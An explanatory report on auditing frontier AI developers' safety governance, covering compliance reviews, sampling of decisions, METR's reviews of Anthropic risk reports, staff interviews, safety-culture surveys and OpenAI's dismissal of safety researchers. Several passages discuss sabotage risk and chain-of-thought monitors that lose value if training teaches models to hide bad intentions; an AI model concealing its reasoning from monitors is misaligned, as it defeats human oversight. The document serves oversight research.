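The auditor first requests organisation charts, policies, committee minutes, risk registers (lists of known risks and who is responsible for them) and logs from the systems that staff use to approve and carry out work. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) sorts a reviewer's sources into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describe how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources, such as approval emails and request tickets, show how it carries out its policies. Operational sources include everyday messages, staff interviews and walkthroughs, in which a reviewer follows a workflow from start to finish and notes who is responsible for each step. Technical sources come from the models and the computer systems around them.

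To trace decisions, auditors need at least the first three tiers in a usable form. For example, a ticket exported from an approval system normally shows when people created and edited it, but a PDF of the same ticket may not.

The auditor also needs old versions of each policy, because it has to judge each decision by the rules in force on the day it was made. AI developers change their rules often. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had rewritten two thresholds by the time of its August 2026 risk report. The threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic stated that its models may give threat actors significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

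Next, the auditor picks a decision, preferably one that somebody opposed, and looks for the first warning, which may be much older than the official file. The auditor then follows the warning to the sign-off, noting who received it at each step, what detail it had lost by then, and who could have acted on it. Finally, the auditor compares this sequence with what the rule required.

A hypothetical developer's safety framework has two rules for releases. The safety lead must receive the test results at least five working days before the release committee decides, and the committee must answer any objection in writing before it approves the release. The auditor receives the official release file and can also search the company's chat, email and server records.

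| Date | Event | Where the auditor finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | An engineer warns that the model will explain a dangerous laboratory step if the user splits the question into parts | Team chat |
| 5 March | The head of product promises a large customer the model for 24 March | Email |
| 6 March | Operations staff reserve servers for a public launch | Server records |
| 9 March | The safety lead receives the test results | Release file |
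| 13 March | The safety lead objects and asks for two more weeks of testing | Release file |
| 16 March | The committee replies that a new filter solves the problem | Release file |
| 17 March | The committee approves the release | Release file |
| 24 March | The company releases the model | Public announcement |

The release file is complete and contains no breach of either rule. The safety lead had the results six working days before the approval, and the committee answered the objection in writing. But the email and the server records suggest that the company had in effect decided by 6 March, before the safety lead had seen any results and a week before the objection.

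There may be an innocent explanation, since companies often book servers and give customers a target date before making a final decision. The auditor can check whether the promise to the customer was conditional, how much it would have cost to cancel the servers, and whether the committee has ever moved a launch date because of an objection. The auditor should also find out what happened to the engineer's warning, because the release file has no record of the problem until eleven days later.

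If the innocent explanation fails, a reviewer can fairly conclude that the company followed its rule but that the rule gave the safety lead no influence over the release. A reviewer who checked only for compliance would miss this lack of influence.

### How many decisions to check

Tracing one decision can show how a process fails but not how often. For routine decisions, such as changes to what an AI agent is allowed to do, the auditor can check a random sample to estimate how often the process fails.

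Suppose that a share p of all decisions bypassed review. A randomly chosen decision went through review with probability 1 − p, and all k decisions in a sample did so with probability (1 − p)^k. The auditor therefore finds at least one bypass with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 5% of decisions bypassed review, an auditor who samples 20 decisions has about a 64% chance of finding at least one that did, and an auditor who samples 59 has about a 95% chance. If only 1% bypassed review, a sample of 59 gives about a 45% chance, and the auditor needs to sample 299 decisions to reach 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires a sample of about 3/p decisions, where p is the proportion that bypassed review.

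The formula applies when the company made far more decisions than the auditor samples. If the company made only 40 decisions and two bypassed review, a sample of 20 has a 76% chance of including at least one of those two, somewhat higher than the formula gives. Developers release so few major models that an auditor can check every release and sample only the routine decisions.

It is less safe to assume that the auditor recognises every bypass in the sample. An auditor who read only the release file in the invented example would have counted that release as properly reviewed. If the auditor recognises only half of the bypasses, the chance of finding one in a sample of 59 falls from 95% to about 78%. Tracing a few decisions thoroughly may therefore be better than checking many for a signature.

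Even a very large sample is unreliable if the company supplies an incomplete list. Suppose that a developer made 2,000 decisions in a year and that 100 of them bypassed review. Staff compile the auditor's list from the review system, which contains only decisions submitted for review. The list has 1,900 entries and no bypasses, so the auditor would find none even by reading all of it. If 20 of the 100 bypasses did get onto the list, they would make up about 1% of it, and a sample of 59 would have about a 46% chance of including at least one. The auditor would still believe that the chance was 95%, as it would be with a complete list. This can happen without any dishonesty, because the review system is the obvious place to look for a list of decisions.

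The auditor can avoid this problem by building the list from records that exist whether or not a review took place, such as deployment logs, changes to access permissions and bills for computing power. Financial auditors work in both directions for the same reason. They trace entries in the accounts to deliveries to check that the entries are genuine, and trace deliveries to entries to check that the accounts are complete. At an AI developer, the second check means listing every model used inside or outside the company and looking for its approval.

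### Making a safety framework checkable

An auditor can't use a rule to assess a decision if the rule is too vague to break. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 framework, under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic would comply with this clause whether or not it consulted anyone. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing such clauses with if-then commitments, which name the conditions under which the company must act.

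Homewood and colleagues propose reviewing only whether a company complies with its framework. Their proposal doesn't cover what they call an adequacy review, which would assess whether the framework itself is good. They describe three ways to assess compliance. In the cheapest, the reviewer grades the company's compliance with each commitment as written, using grades such as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant. The grades are easy to understand, but two reviewers could interpret a vague commitment differently.

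The second way is to turn the framework into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can check. One of their invented examples concerns a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use. The controls for keeping the safety case accurate after release include appointing two people to monitor it, reviewing possible threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of controls and marks each one as implemented or not. This is much more precise, but it still allows decoupling, because a company can appoint two monitors who never look at the safety case. The reviewer would have to ask what the monitors did last quarter. The company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls before the review begins, so a reviewer should also check whether the controls leave out any difficult commitments.

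The third way is to grade how mature each process is on a five-level scale. For a commitment to forecast dangerous capabilities, a company at the lowest level makes few or no forecasts, while one at the third level, which companies often aim for, makes them consistently and uses them fully in management decisions. This method suits activities that a yes-or-no question describes badly, such as handling warnings. However, Homewood and colleagues note that reviewers seldom use it for compliance and that it is expensive to set up.

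Homewood and colleagues discuss six design questions, including how to assess compliance. They combine their answers into three packages, in which "the Big Four" means the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the field |
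| What do they use? | Structural sources | Structural and procedural sources, and staff interviews | All four tiers |
| How do they assess compliance? | Framework as written | A few controls | A full set of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for key stakeholders | A summary, with details for key stakeholders |
| What does noncompliance delay? | Nothing | Certain actions, until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions, until the company complies in key areas |
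| When does it happen? | As needed | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

An auditor using the minimalist package would probably approve the hypothetical release, since organisation charts and board minutes would not mention the email to the customer. Homewood and colleagues accept that structural sources alone give limited assurance. The two wider packages pair accounting firms with evaluation firms because accounting firms know how to review compliance but know little about frontier AI, and evaluation firms such as METR had the opposite problem when the paper appeared.

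Access to more records also changes how people write them. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that leave no trace. An auditor who announces that they will read the team chat may find fewer warnings in it the following year. The researchers also suggest that a company review its own compliance before the audit and fix what it finds. That saves money but could leave the auditor with unusually tidy records. The auditor should therefore also ask for the internal review, which the researchers include among the structural sources.

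The paper is a design proposal, and its evidence for the benefits of compliance reviews comes from other industries. By the time it appeared, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The closest published work at an AI developer is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of a particular kind of catastrophe. METR checks the argument against non-public evidence. This resembles tracing a decision, except that METR starts from the company's conclusion.

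The first report concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, and the evidence it had used to rule that Claude Opus 4 was below a threshold for autonomy. METR then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which its own judgement would depend, and asked the company to let employees see the answers so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

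Some questions were about the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic monitors this text for signs of bad intentions, which is less useful if training has taught the model to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

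METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside Anthropic. It looks like a small case of structural secrecy, in which the people answering the checklist did not know something that others in the company knew. The case is good evidence that follow-up questions can expose such problems at a cooperative company, but weaker evidence of what an auditor could find alone, since Anthropic discovered the error in its own investigation. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into the models. It also planned to check the answers by interviewing staff, but had completed only one interview by the time it published.

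METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. That answer, like an empty incident log, means little unless employees are willing to report problems. METR made a similar point about incidents when it recommended that Anthropic do more to collect and document them, and share them with reviewers, so that a claim to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing.

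METR agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised the report, the published review listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones. Anthropic largely agreed with METR's review and its own internal team's review, but did not endorse every concern.

These revisions probably improved the report, but they also kept the public from seeing the weaker draft. METR has since found a way to keep both versions on record. In March 2026, it published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version issued in February and one of a revised version, with an appendix on how the reviews differed (METR, 2026). For these reviews, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

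METR was much more critical in May 2026 of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. It concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer similar surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. METR had more information than the published summary, including the survey questions and details of Anthropic's follow-up with participants.

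Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence that included its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. This matters in an organisational audit because a company that reaches the right answer through poor reasoning may later reach a wrong answer through the same reasoning.

METR has also compared what Anthropic tells the public with what it writes in private. In 2025, METR found that Anthropic had marked every redaction and had reasonable grounds for each. METR also persuaded the company to summarise some of the redacted information that mattered most to the argument.

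The comparison that METR published on 5 November, for the August 2026 report, was less favourable. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. NDTV quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

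The public and private versions are consistent, because a company can think the true figure is probably below two and still consider a higher one plausible. But the public version left out the company's doubt, and readers could not have learned of it from other public documents. Someone who read only the public report would have had less reason to think it plausible, as METR did, that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

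In all these reviews, METR started from a report that Anthropic had chosen to write. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring because Anthropic had disclosed so many of its mistakes, but only assuming it had not left out the worst ones. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web reported that the trust had not asked for one.

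### One process at four developers

For its 2026 Frontier Risk Report, METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the same kinds of evidence over the same four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, rather than starting from a document that a company had written. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

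The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on some earlier agreements. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR plans to repeat the process periodically rather than when new models are released, so a developer could not avoid scrutiny by keeping a model in-house.

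However, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without the public finding out. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have withdrawn, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth developer took part and did so. The list of companies may be incomplete, just as a list of decisions can be, and the company with the most to hide has the strongest reason to leave. METR has said openly that it offered this option because its work depends on good relationships with companies and the process had no established template. Some of the four might not have joined without it.

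The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledged that the companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. METR itself left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

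These choices do limited damage to a report on what AI agents could do, but they would do more to an organisational audit. The most important finding in such an audit may be an unflattering detail, such as a manager who ignored two warnings, and one of an outsider's main advantages is the ability to compare companies. METR stated that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

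### What happened when financial auditors checked controls

AI audits are too new for anyone to know how many problems they miss. Financial audits provide a better test, because companies sometimes have to correct their accounts years later, and researchers can then examine what the company and its auditor originally reported.

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX 404) requires listed companies to report whether the internal controls over their accounts work. For larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. If a company finds a material weakness (a flaw that could let a serious error into the accounts), it must disclose it.

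Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had corrected their accounts and that had weak controls at the time of the original errors. Only 32.4% of these companies reported the weaknesses during the period of the errors. Most of the others, along with their auditors, reported that their controls were effective. The share that reported weaknesses also fell over time.

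The sample includes only companies that later corrected their accounts, so it does not show that financial auditors miss two thirds of all weak controls. A company that reports a weakness early and fixes it may never need a correction, and so would be left out. Rice and Weber caution that their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls never led to a correction. But even with a legal mandate, established standards and long experience, these auditors usually gave no warning in the cases that later proved serious. Reviewers of AI developers have none of these advantages, so a clean report from them should inspire even less confidence.

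Rice and Weber also report that companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they were large, needed outside capital or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. Frontier AI developers tend to be large and to need a lot of capital, and some have other business with the firms that assess them. Disclosure was more likely where the auditor put in more effort, or where the company had recently changed its auditor or managers. These are correlations, but they support giving auditors more time and replacing them now and then.

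A later study suggests that reporting weaknesses honestly may expose companies to penalties. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu examined 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News (2015). The American Accounting Association, which publicised the study, noted that penalties were more likely for companies that had reported weaknesses than for those that had not, even among companies with evidence of deliberate misstatement. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

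AI developers face a similar incentive. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review showing that a company knew about a potential harm and did not respond appropriately could help establish negligence in court. A cautious company might therefore keep fewer records of warnings, which would leave an auditor with little to trace. Lawmakers who want developers to keep honest records would have to make hiding a known problem at least as damaging to the company as recording it.

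## Interviewing and surveying staff

If a company keeps few records of warnings, an auditor can still ask the staff who gave them. Staff can also describe what somebody said in a meeting, why an objection came late and which rules everyone ignores. But they may forget, make themselves look better or keep quiet to protect their jobs, so the auditor has to plan whom to question, what to ask and how to check the answers.

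### Asking about the last case

An employee asked "How does your company handle objections to a release?" will usually describe the official procedure, which the auditor has already read. The auditor will learn more by asking about the last time somebody objected: who it was, whom they told, what happened next and when they got an answer. The reply contains names and dates that the auditor can look up. Asking for the last case, rather than for an example, also stops the employee from picking a flattering one. The last case may be unusual, so the auditor should also ask about the one before it. The psychologist John Flanagan described a related method, which grew out of wartime research on military pilots, in *The Critical Incident Technique* (1954).

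The auditor should first interview people who took part in a particular decision, then randomly select others from a complete list of employees and contractors, because managers who choose the interviewees will tend to choose people they trust. Support staff are easy to overlook, but the person who reserves the servers may know when a launch date really became final. Former employees have less to lose by talking, although some have a grievance and others have signed agreements to keep quiet.

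The auditor should ask people of different ranks the same questions. In the hypothetical release described earlier, eleven days passed between an engineer's warning on 2 March and the first record of the problem in the release file. Suppose the auditor asks four people when they first heard of the problem and what they did about it.

| Person | Answer |
|---|---|
| Engineer | Told her manager on 2 March that the company could not release the model in that state |
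| Her manager | Mentioned "some prompts that need more testing" in his weekly report on 4 March |
| Safety lead | Saw the test results on 9 March, but understood how serious the problem was only when she talked to the engineer on 12 March |
| Head of product | Heard of no serious problem before the safety lead objected on 13 March |

All four may be telling the truth. The weekly report weakened the warning, an example of structural secrecy, and the auditor now knows to ask for that report. An auditor who had interviewed only the head of product would have concluded that nobody had raised a concern in time.

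Reading the weekly report would be an example of triangulation, which means checking a finding against independent kinds of evidence, such as records, interviews and observation. Three employees who repeat the same rumour count as one source because their accounts are not independent.

Triangulation also helps protect interviewees. If an interview leads the auditor to a document, the published report can cite the document and leave out the interview. Removing a name is often not enough, because only two or three people may have known about a particular test. An auditor can make sources harder to identify by interviewing more people than necessary, meeting them away from the office and reporting survey results only for groups above a minimum size. The auditor should keep notes on their own computer, because they can't promise confidentiality for notes on a machine the company controls. Before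 each interview, the auditor should tell the employee what the contract allows the company to see.

### The World Management Survey

The best-tested interview of this kind comes from economics. For the World Management Survey, trained interviewers telephone managers, ask how their company works in practice and score the answers. *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2007) reports on interviews at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. In summer 2004, business-school students interviewed plant managers for about 50 minutes each and scored 18 practices in factory operations, monitoring, targets and incentives from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Bloom and Van Reenen chose plant managers because they were senior enough to have an overview but still close to daily work.

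The interviewers asked open questions, such as how a company promoted people rather than whether it promoted them by length of service. They continued until they had heard enough examples to judge the company's usual practice. They began with factory operations and ended with the most sensitive subjects, such as pay and dismissals. The managers did not know that anyone was scoring them, so they had less reason to give the answer that sounded best. The interviewers knew nothing about a company's finances, so its success could not influence their scores. A Stanford ethics committee accepted the deception because it was minor and temporary, and the researchers sent managers an explanation afterwards.

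An auditor can't copy the deception, because everyone at an AI developer would know why the auditor was there. Interviewers with no opinion of OpenAI or Anthropic are also hard to find. But the auditor can keep the scoring scheme private and ask a colleague to score transcripts that have the company's name removed.

To find out how much the scores depended on chance, the researchers interviewed 64 of the companies twice. The second interview had a different interviewer and a different manager, usually at another plant. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.734, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Bloom and Van Reenen estimated that measurement error accounted for 42% of the variation in scores for single practices, but 25% of the variation in companies' average scores, because averaging 18 practices partly cancels out the errors.

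An auditor usually wants to know about a single practice, such as whether managers respect a safety officer's veto. If r is the share of variation in one interview's scores that reflects real differences, and the errors in different interviews are independent, the corresponding share for the average of k interviews is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For a single practice, r is 0.58. Two interviews raise the share to about 0.73, roughly what one interview achieves for a company's overall management, and four raise it to about 0.85. The figures apply to factories, but they suggest that an auditor should not judge a practice from one interview. The formula fails if everyone slants their answers in the same direction, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person.

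Bloom and Van Reenen found some more ordinary bias. Senior managers interviewed on a Friday morning gave the highest-scoring answers on average, and junior managers interviewed on a Monday afternoon gave the lowest. With hundreds of interviews, the researchers could correct for this statistically. An auditor with 20 interviews can't do that, but can at least avoid interviewing all the executives on one day and all the engineers on another.

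In later rounds, a second member of the research team listened to many of the calls and scored them separately. This tested whether two people scored the same answers alike. The repeat interviews were a harder test, because the manager and the answers changed too.

Bloom and Van Reenen compared the scores with company accounts and stock-market data to check that managers weren't just talking well. Companies with higher scores were more productive and profitable, grew faster, had a higher market value relative to their assets and were more likely to survive. The link with productivity weakened by almost half when the researchers accounted for capital and materials, but it remained statistically significant. They did not claim that good management caused the better results. Bloom, Dorgan and colleagues found a similar link in a larger study of more than 4,000 manufacturing operations, *Management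 Practice & Productivity* (2007). By 2017 the project had covered more than 20,000 firms, according to Bloom's *Management and the Wealth of Nations* (2017).

The managers' own opinions were much less informative. Raffaella Sadun, Bloom and Van Reenen wrote in *Why Do We Undervalue Competent Management?* (2017) that interviewers also asked managers to rate how well their company was run. Most gave flattering ratings, which had little connection with the interviewers' scores. The same managers had just described their practices accurately enough for an outsider to score them, so an auditor would do better to ask an executive for examples of the company's practices than for an opinion of how well it is run.

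The World Management Survey has no questions about safety, and Bloom and Van Reenen left out very large companies because one or two interviews would reveal too little about them. Teams at an AI developer may differ as much as plants at a large manufacturer. The survey is good evidence for its interviewing method, but nobody has shown that a high score would make an AI developer safer.

### What safety-culture surveys measure

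Questionnaires reach far more people than interviews can. In a safety-culture survey, employees say how strongly they agree with statements about their workplace, for example that safety takes priority over production or that they are not afraid to report their own mistakes.

*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) describes a test of such a survey at American nuclear power plants. Morrow and Barnes worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which supervises the plants, and Koves for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body. In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly selected employees and long-term contractors at each site received an email invitation. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. They worked at 63 sites, 97% of those operating in the country. One of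 the two missing sites opted out because it was preparing for another review, and the other was left out because of an administrative error.

Respondents rated 110 statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers kept the 60 that worked best and grouped them into nine factors, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, and a questioning attitude. They then compared each site's average score with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table gives the correlations for eight of these measures. A negative correlation means that sites with better survey scores had fewer problems, and "n.s." means the result was not statistically significant.

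| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Allegations by site personnel to the NRC | −0.21 (n.s.) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings about how the site identifies and fixes problems | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Extra oversight by the NRC | −0.23 (n.s.) | −0.30 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Human errors | −0.36 | −0.22 (n.s.) |
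| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (n.s.) | −0.31 |
| Staff accidents | 0.01 (n.s.) | −0.25 (n.s.) |

Across all eleven measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations were significant, far more than would be likely by chance. These correlations were moderate, and squaring them shows that the two measures in each pair shared between about 7% and 20% of their variation. An auditor could not use the survey alone to tell which plant would have an emergency shutdown. Morrow and colleagues also caution that one survey cannot establish cause. Staff at a plant that has just had a bad year may be gloomier and so give lower scores.

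The allegations are especially relevant to an auditor. At sites where staff reported less of a questioning attitude, more people took safety concerns to the NRC in the same year (a correlation of −0.41) and the next (−0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that employees go to the regulator when they lose confidence in how the plant handles problems. Accident rates are among the most common measures of safety, but staff accidents had no significant correlation with the overall score in either year. A company can have few injuries and still discourage people from reporting a dangerous fault.

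Statements about personal responsibility, such as that it is the respondent's job to raise safety concerns, were nearly useless. Scores averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with most measures of performance. Almost everyone thinks well of their own attitude, so an auditor learns more by asking what managers and colleagues do.

Average survey results can hide differences between ranks and departments. An auditor who looks only at the average could miss that managers think staff can speak freely and the people below them don't. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety Culture Perception Survey*, a sample report for a fictitious nuclear plant, breaks respondents down by department, type of work and supervisory position. Even with such a breakdown, a survey may miss differences between groups. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture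 in nuclear power* found that, at one nuclear plant, a specialised safety-culture scale did not distinguish between groups that should have differed.

Repeating the nuclear study in AI would be difficult because there are far fewer than 63 frontier AI developers, and they have no shared record of shutdowns and inspection findings to compare with survey scores. An auditor could still use a survey within one company to compare teams, or repeat it each year to see whether the answers get worse. Morrow and colleagues point out that there is no established threshold for a healthy safety culture, so an auditor could not pass a company just because its score was above a certain number.

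### Whether a questionnaire can capture culture

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at MIT, doubted that questionnaires measure culture at all. He defined culture as the assumptions a group has learned while solving its problems and teaches to new members as the correct way to think. Power Magazine, a trade publication for the electricity industry, describes these assumptions as the deepest of three layers. The outer layer is what an observer can see, such as procedures and safety posters, and the middle layer is the values people say they hold. The observer has to infer the assumptions from these two layers.

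Schein objected that researchers who write a questionnaire do not know in advance which assumptions matter in a particular organisation, so they may ask about the wrong things. Employees may interpret a question differently from its author, or may not answer honestly. They also cannot report an assumption they have never noticed because they take it for granted. In his view, a survey captures how people currently perceive their workplace (its climate) and the values they are willing to state. He preferred to discuss with groups of employees why their practices contradicted their stated values.

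An AI developer might score well on a survey question about whether safety comes first because its staff sincerely believe it does. But they might also share an unstated assumption that a rival will build any dangerous model they delay, so releasing it quickly is the safe choice. A survey that didn't mention rivals would miss that assumption.

The results from nuclear plants partly answer Schein's objection. What the survey measured had some connection with how the plants performed, so an auditor may find it useful even if it isn't culture in Schein's sense. Morrow and colleagues, who use his definition, agree that a survey is only one indicator and not a full assessment.

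Regulators have responded to the problem by combining methods. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, began supervising behaviour and culture at financial institutions after the 2008 financial crisis, and described its approach in *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015). Its teams include psychologists and financial supervisors. They study how leaders behave, how a board makes decisions and how its members communicate, then look for the group dynamics and shared beliefs behind this behaviour. They read documents, use questionnaires, interview directors and managers, and sit in on board meetings.

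The supervisors can use each method to check the others. If a director says in an interview that the board welcomes dissent, they can look in the minutes for a recent disagreement, ask other directors how it ended, and watch a board meeting to see what happens when someone contradicts the chair. If nobody contradicts the chair, they have a reason to doubt the director's description, though people may behave differently when a supervisor is in the room.

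The Dutch method is a closer model for auditing an AI developer than a survey alone, because it examines how particular groups make decisions. But an invited auditor, unlike a central bank, needs the company's consent to attend a board meeting. Confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking most of the central bank's judgements on individual banks, so there is little public evidence of how often they are right.

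### Grading AI developers with a company questionnaire

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers from the outside. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, it collected public evidence on nine companies and sent each a questionnaire. The index covers 37 indicators in six areas, from dangerous-capability tests to governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged the grades.

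The questionnaire had 35 questions, many of them about whistleblowing policies. The others concerned outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety teams and practices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Answering the survey is one of the indicators, which gives companies a reason to take part, but the grades therefore partly measure cooperation.

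For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. The other five received a D− or an F. Some of the experts' comments concern what an organisational audit should examine. They found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without executives' agreement, and recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. They thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable but that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a signatory from criticising the company. This looks like decoupling, and the institute could detect it because the enforcement had become public.

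The Future of Life Institute sends its questionnaire to companies rather than to a sample of employees, so the answers describe official policy. One indicator covers whether staff feel safe reporting problems, but its evidence comes from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third parties. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling whether a company does little or only discloses little, and accepts that its method may undervalue safety culture.

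Because of these limits, the index is more useful for comparing companies' promises than for checking whether they keep them. It gives an auditor questions to ask each company, such as who at Google DeepMind has actually stopped a deployment. A good grade is weak evidence of how a company treats an employee who raises a concern. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the edition does not cover the dispute that began at OpenAI that autumn.

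### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

The dismissals followed an inquiry into a leak. On 1 September, the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing information about its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni says investigators named that researcher as Ryan Greenblatt. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had used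 disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had done wrong. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni, who had also raised this concern, said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations.

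Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed the access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it. She told The Wall Street Journal she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

OpenAI says that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also told the newspaper that it had no objection to Wang's access in itself. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement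 in which the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The company also agreed with the researchers that developers should preserve the ability to monitor their models.

OpenAI has not published details of the violations, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers have not proved that the stated reason was a pretext. An auditor with access to the files could test both accounts by reading the policies in force at the time and the evidence from the leak inquiry. Comparing the researchers with employees who broke the same rules but had not criticised the company would be most revealing. If OpenAI had only warned those employees, the researchers' account would be more plausible.

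OpenAI's staff may be afraid to speak openly in interviews with an auditor, whichever account of the firings is true. Korbak said colleagues had told him that they were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, and Balesni wrote that some feared searches of their phones, as CNBC reported. Both men are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of how widespread the fear is. But an employee who knows only that Korbak dealt with METR and then lost his job has a reason to be careful. Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

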